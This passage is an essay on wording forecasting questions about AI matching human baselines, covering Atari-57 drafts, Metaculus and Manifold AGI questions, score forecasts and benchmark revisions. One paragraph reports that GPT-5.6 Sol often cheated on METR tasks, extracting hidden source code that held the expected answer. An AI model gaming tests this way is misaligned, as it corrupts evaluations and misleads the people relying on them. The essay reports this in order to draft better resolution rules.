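The drafts below turn the 2016 question into one about the tester, one about the best living players and one about the records. All of them keep the end of 2026 as the deadline, because the survey's respondents gave even odds for that year. They also share these terms:

> The games are the 57 on which DeepMind tested Agent57, in their default settings, on the Arcade Learning Environment or an exact copy of it. One program with one set of settings must play them all. It may train on each game separately and for any length of time, but only from the screen and the score. It may not use game-specific knowledge, including written guides and recordings of human play. A report with the score for every game must be public by 23:59 UTC on December 31, 2026. The platform's staff will decide from that report, counting any game without a score as a failure.

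The ban on written guides would have seemed odd in 2016. Today's language models have probably read advice on many of these games, so a question that allowed guides would be about something else.

The version with the tester as the baseline is the easiest to write:

> Will a program beat the professional tester on all 57 games? The baseline is the human scores that Badia and colleagues published in March 2020. Each test game lasts at most 30 minutes, and the program's score on each game is its average over at least three training runs. The report must give a 95% interval for the number of games on which the program beats the tester, and the lower end of that interval must be 57.

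This question resolves as "yes" because of MEME, whose interval in 2022 was 57 to 57. Agent57 would probably have failed in 2020, because its lead at Skiing was small compared with the variation between its runs. The 30-minute limit favors the machines, since the human tester had only five minutes in the original 49 games. A five-minute limit would be fairer, but Agent57's published scores come from longer games and couldn't settle the question.

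For the best living players, somebody has to organise a contest:

> Will a program match the best living players? For each game, the organisers invite the holder of the highest score on Twin Galaxies on January 1, 2026. If that person declines, they invite the next-highest scorer, down to the tenth. The person has a month to practise on the emulator. The person and the program then each play the game ten times in real time, with the sound off and a 30-minute limit. The program may move its joystick at most 15 times a second. It passes a game if its average score is at least as high as the person's. The answer is yes if the program passes at least seven-eighths of the games. If the contest covers fewer than 40 games, the question is void.

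Both sides' scores are averages, which removes the main unfairness of comparing a machine's average with a human record. The pass mark is seven-eighths, or 50 of 57, because luck can strongly affect a ten-game average. A program with a 95% chance of winning each ten-game comparison would win all 57 only about 5% of the time, but it would win at least 50 about 99% of the time.

The question is void if no contest is held, because the contest could take up to 285 hours of play on each side and perhaps nobody would pay for it. If the question resolved as "no" instead, its probability would mostly reflect whether anyone would fund the contest.

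The third version needs no human players, but it needs more repairs:

> Will a program match every record on the list that Toromanoff and colleagues took from Twin Galaxies on July 25, 2019? The list covers 54 of the 57 games. The other three games and any newer records don't count. The program plays each game 100 times, and its best score counts. Play stops after 100 hours, or after five minutes without a point. If the score counter overflows and restarts, the resolver adds back the lost points. If a published analysis shows that a record is impossible in the emulated game, the highest possible score in that game replaces it. If Twin Galaxies has withdrawn a record as false, that game drops out.

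Every sentence of the question after the third prevents either a problem researchers have met or a false record of the kind Twin Galaxies has had to remove. The published results are averages, so they don't settle this version. The best single agent's average equalled or beat 22 of the 54 records by 2023, and its best game in 100 might have matched a few more. The question resolves as "no" unless a laboratory reports the full test by the deadline, although the tester version resolved as "yes" four years earlier.

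### Wordings in use

Metaculus has asked about Montezuma's Revenge more than once. *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge* (2017) drew 90 forecasters, who estimated June 2019. *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* added a limit of under 30 minutes, and its 59 forecasters had a median of June 2025. The two groups may have answered years apart, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

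Neither headline mentions a human. "Competency" could mean a beginner's score or the tester's. Thirty minutes could mean half an hour of play (108,000 frames) or half an hour of real time, in which a laboratory could run thousands of copies of the game at once. Detailed criteria can settle points like these, but people often quote only a forecast's headline.

Montezuma's Revenge is also part of a much more famous question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The question defined AGI as one system that could pass four tests, "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human". The system had to pass a text-based Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from person), score at least 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT (a US university entrance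 exam), and explore all 24 rooms of the game after less than 100 hours of play.

The resolver checks only the four thresholds, so the reference to a college-educated human doesn't affect the answer. It is also doubtful that a typical college graduate could meet them. By definition, three-quarters of SAT takers score below the 75th percentile, and the question cites no evidence that a typical graduate could find all 24 rooms in 100 hours. For a machine, 100 hours is a strict limit of 21.6 million frames, and MEME needed 18 times as many to pass the human tester on its slowest game.

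Language models created a gap in the question's wording that the author could hardly have foreseen. The system must have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, but developers now train models on so much text from the internet that an outsider can't check this. It is also unclear whether the 100-hour limit covers only play or whether reading a map of the labyrinth also counts toward it.

The rules on evidence are also loose. The question can resolve on a "confident credible statement" from the developers, without a demonstration. In a dispute, the author and two experts of his choice would vote. Metaculus' present guidelines would not allow such a vote, since they reserve the decision for the site's staff.

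Metaculus later retitled the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which is much closer to what the tests measure. When 1,516 people had answered, the median forecast was November 2027.

A second Metaculus question, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies, sets a higher bar. Its tests have to be "completable by at least some humans", which doesn't require any one person to be able to pass them all. They include a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine and everyone can send pictures and sound. The question also needs to put a number on "reliably pass", because a machine that fools the judges in 60% of conversations might or might not qualify.

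In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave median dates of August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one. The general system's question sets a higher human standard, which may account for part of the four-year gap, but its tests are also harder, and the forecasts can't show how much each contributes.

On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will a single model achieve superhuman performance on all OpenAI gym environments* set a deadline of 2025. Gym is a software package of tasks for programs that learn, from Atari games to simulated robots and tiny text puzzles. Many of the tasks have no human score, so on those the model had to beat the best result from two years before its publication.

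The fallback lets the question resolve when a task has no human score, but it replaces the human with an older program. A model could count as "superhuman" on a simulated robot without anyone knowing how well a person would control it. The rule also fails if an older program has already reached a task's maximum score, because no model can do better and a strict resolver would always have to answer "no". For tasks that do have a human score, the criteria don't specify which one to use, so the Atari games could be judged against the tester's scores or the records.

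The traders mostly discussed what researchers would find worth their time. One thought a laboratory could train such a model but might not bother with the text puzzles. That trader put the chance that a laboratory would deliberately train on everything at about 20%, then added 20 points for less direct routes and 10 for possibilities not yet considered, for a total of 50%. The market price was 25%.

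*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) requires AGI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is clearer than "typical" or "some" because it names both a population and a position in it. But someone still has to choose how to rank the professionals. The top tenth of lawyers by income, by cases won and by colleagues' opinion are different people, and the top tenth also differs between countries. Because AGI has to pass this threshold in every occupation, the date depends on the hardest one.

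The institute asks for the chance that most of its expert panel will agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% by 2100. A vote always produces a result, but it makes the forecast partly about what the panel's members will think, and the membership could change a great deal by 2100.

### Forecasting the score instead

A forecaster can avoid choosing a baseline by predicting the score itself. Anyone can apply a baseline afterwards, including one that nobody had thought of when the question opened. If the forecast is a full range of possible scores, it also gives a probability for each baseline:

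chance of beating a baseline = 1 − (chance that the score is at or below it)

For example, Metaculus asked forecasters in *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) to predict the best score by January 2022 from a program without built-in knowledge of the game. The 42 forecasters gave a median of about 81,000 points, a 25% chance of more than 379,500 and a 12.8% chance of more than 1.5 million. The human record on Toromanoff and colleagues' list is 1,219,200, so without being asked about the record, the forecasters implicitly gave machines a chance of between 12.8% and 25% of beating it.

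The result was 43,791 points, about nine times the tester's score of 4,753 but under 4% of the record, which is enough to answer both questions.

The result, 43,791 points, was also below the range the forecasters considered most likely. Their forecast for a year later was further off. In Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021), the median for February 2023 was 1.08 million points, and the result was still 43,791, apparently because nobody had published a better qualifying score. Asking for a score removes the dispute about the baseline, but the score can still stop rising if researchers lose interest in the game.

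The 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed was more encouraging. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the best scores at the end of the year.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
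| OSWorld | Everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench has a built-in human baseline. A score of 0 is the performance of each task's starting code, and 1 is a level set by human experts. At least half the forecasters expected machines to pass the experts within the year, and they were right. A yes-or-no question about passing 1.0 would have shown only that they were right. Because the forecasters predicted a score, we also know that the median forecast was off by just 0.03.

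However, the result covers only five of the seven tasks. The overall score would fall below the experts' level if the missing two averaged less than about 0.68, which seems fairly unlikely but possible. Epoch AI also notes that the highest possible average is about 1.82, and some people forecast more than that. A yes-or-no question with a baseline of 2 could never have resolved yes, and its writer might not have noticed.

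For SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 7 points too high. Scores rose 78% as much as forecasters expected if measured from a starting score of 55%, but only 56% as much if measured from the 71.7% that OpenAI's model o3 had already reached. The organisers updated the starting score several weeks after the survey opened, so forecasters had worked from different numbers.

A question about a score still needs nearly all the other details. The OSWorld result first appeared as 66.3%, and a later correction raised it to 72.6%. The FrontierMath forecast matched a score on one version of the benchmark, but Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of that version's problems.

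### When the test changes

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that the model's developer designed.

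A question written in spring 2026 about whether a model's official score would pass 90% that year would have had no answer, because the rules for official scores changed. The April edition of the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) announced that official scores would not use a harness. By September, official scores used two harnesses, which ARC Prize describes as measuring different things.

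Both have a good case. OpenAI had complained in July, in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official software made its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol forget its reasoning after every move. With that reasoning kept and old material condensed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Human players remember why they made their last move, so this arguably makes the comparison with people more equal. ARC Prize replied, as The Decoder reported, that a standard set-up without developers' own settings allows a fair comparison between models. This clause would have settled the matter, and a writer could have drafted it in April:

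> The score is the highest that ARC Prize publishes for the Semi-Private games under the scoring rules of April 20, 2026, regardless of what the run cost. The software around the model must be the same for every developer. Between moves, it may give the model only the record of play and any text the model saved.

The clause describes the software instead of naming it because the name "Standard harness" might also be dropped. Under this clause, Astra's score is 62.7%. The clause mentions cost because ARC Prize caps its runs at $10,000, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that it shows only systems below that limit. Astra's 62.7% score cost about $26,000 and its 99.9% score about $19,000, so a resolver who followed the written rules could have rejected both scores.

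How much the harness matters depends on the baseline. The rules cap a game's score at 100%, the human baseline, so neither result strictly reaches it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. If that also holds for the Semi-Private games, Astra beat the average tester with either harness. It may not hold, because the foundation's documents are inconsistent about which games are harder.

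GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated when METR measured its 50% time horizon. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours, and leaving them out gives 71 hours. A forecast that a model would reach a 24-hour horizon by mid-2026 would be false by the first figure and true by the other two.

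METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. The 95% interval around 11.3 hours runs from 5 to 40, and the one around 71 hours runs from 13 to 11,400. A clause therefore has to cover both the cheating and the doubt:

> The result is METR's point estimate of the 50% time horizon, with every attempt METR classes as cheating counted as a failure. An estimate METR describes as not robust doesn't count, and the question stays open until the deadline.

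The first sentence alone would settle the 24-hour forecast, but the second matters for a lower threshold. With only the first sentence, the estimate of 11.3 hours would have made an 8-hour forecast true, even though the interval includes 5 hours. With the second, the forecaster has to wait for a better measurement. That is safer, but the measurement may not arrive in time if models keep cheating.

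On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. On 12 June, it released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350. Scores rose while the ranking of models stayed much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

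Removing problems from a benchmark can reverse the answer to a forecasting question. Epoch AI cut Tier 4, the hardest section of FrontierMath, from 50 problems to 43. Suppose a question resolves yes if a model solves at least half of Tier 4, and the best model had solved 24 of the original 50, or 48%. If it had failed all seven of the removed problems, its score would rise to 24 of 43, or 56%, even though it had solved no more problems. Any human score from the old version would also need to be recalculated on the remaining 43.

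> If Epoch AI corrects or removes problems before the deadline, the resolver uses scores on the corrected set for both machines and people. A pass on the old set counts only if the machine also passes on the corrected one. If Epoch AI withdraws the benchmark without a replacement, the resolver uses the last published version.

Because 42% of the problems have errors, a question tied to the original version of the benchmark would partly test whether machines repeat the answer key's mistakes. Freezing the version so that everyone knows the target in advance is reasonable for a benchmark with only a few doubtful answers.

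### Precision and relevance

Each condition added to a question can make its answer a worse guide to whether machines play better than people, which is what most people want to know. Few care whether a program matches 54 scores from a website in July 2019. A program could explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge by memorising one sequence of moves, and so pass the test without the general ability it was meant to detect. A much better program could fail the question about the 54 scores because its developers tested only 50 games.

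One approach is to let people judge whether a machine has reached "human level". In the Manifold market *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game*, the author promised to follow the spirit of the question and, if the result was unclear, to ask three people who knew the game and go with the majority. If each judge has an independent 80% chance of reading the question as the author intended, the majority will do so about 90% of the time. That may be good enough for an unusual case, but it is a poor way to choose the baseline, because the judges might have a beginner, a friend or a champion in mind and forecasters can't know which.

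Metaculus recommends splitting a vague question into several precise ones. Instead of asking whether the United States will decline as a world power, a writer can ask about its rank by GDP, the dollar's share of foreign reserves and the national debt. Similarly, asking a separate question about each human baseline works better for superhuman performance than choosing a single compromise baseline. A forecaster who gives machines a 95% chance of beating the tester, 60% of beating the best living players and 10% of beating the records has expressed a clear view of how good machines will be, and later results can show which part of it was wrong.

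Judges are still useful for events the question writer didn't foresee, provided the writer names the judges in advance and has them rule only on those events. The headline should state the baseline, because some people will never read the criteria. "Will a program match the 2019 Atari records by the end of 2026?" is only a few words longer than the same question with "superhuman".
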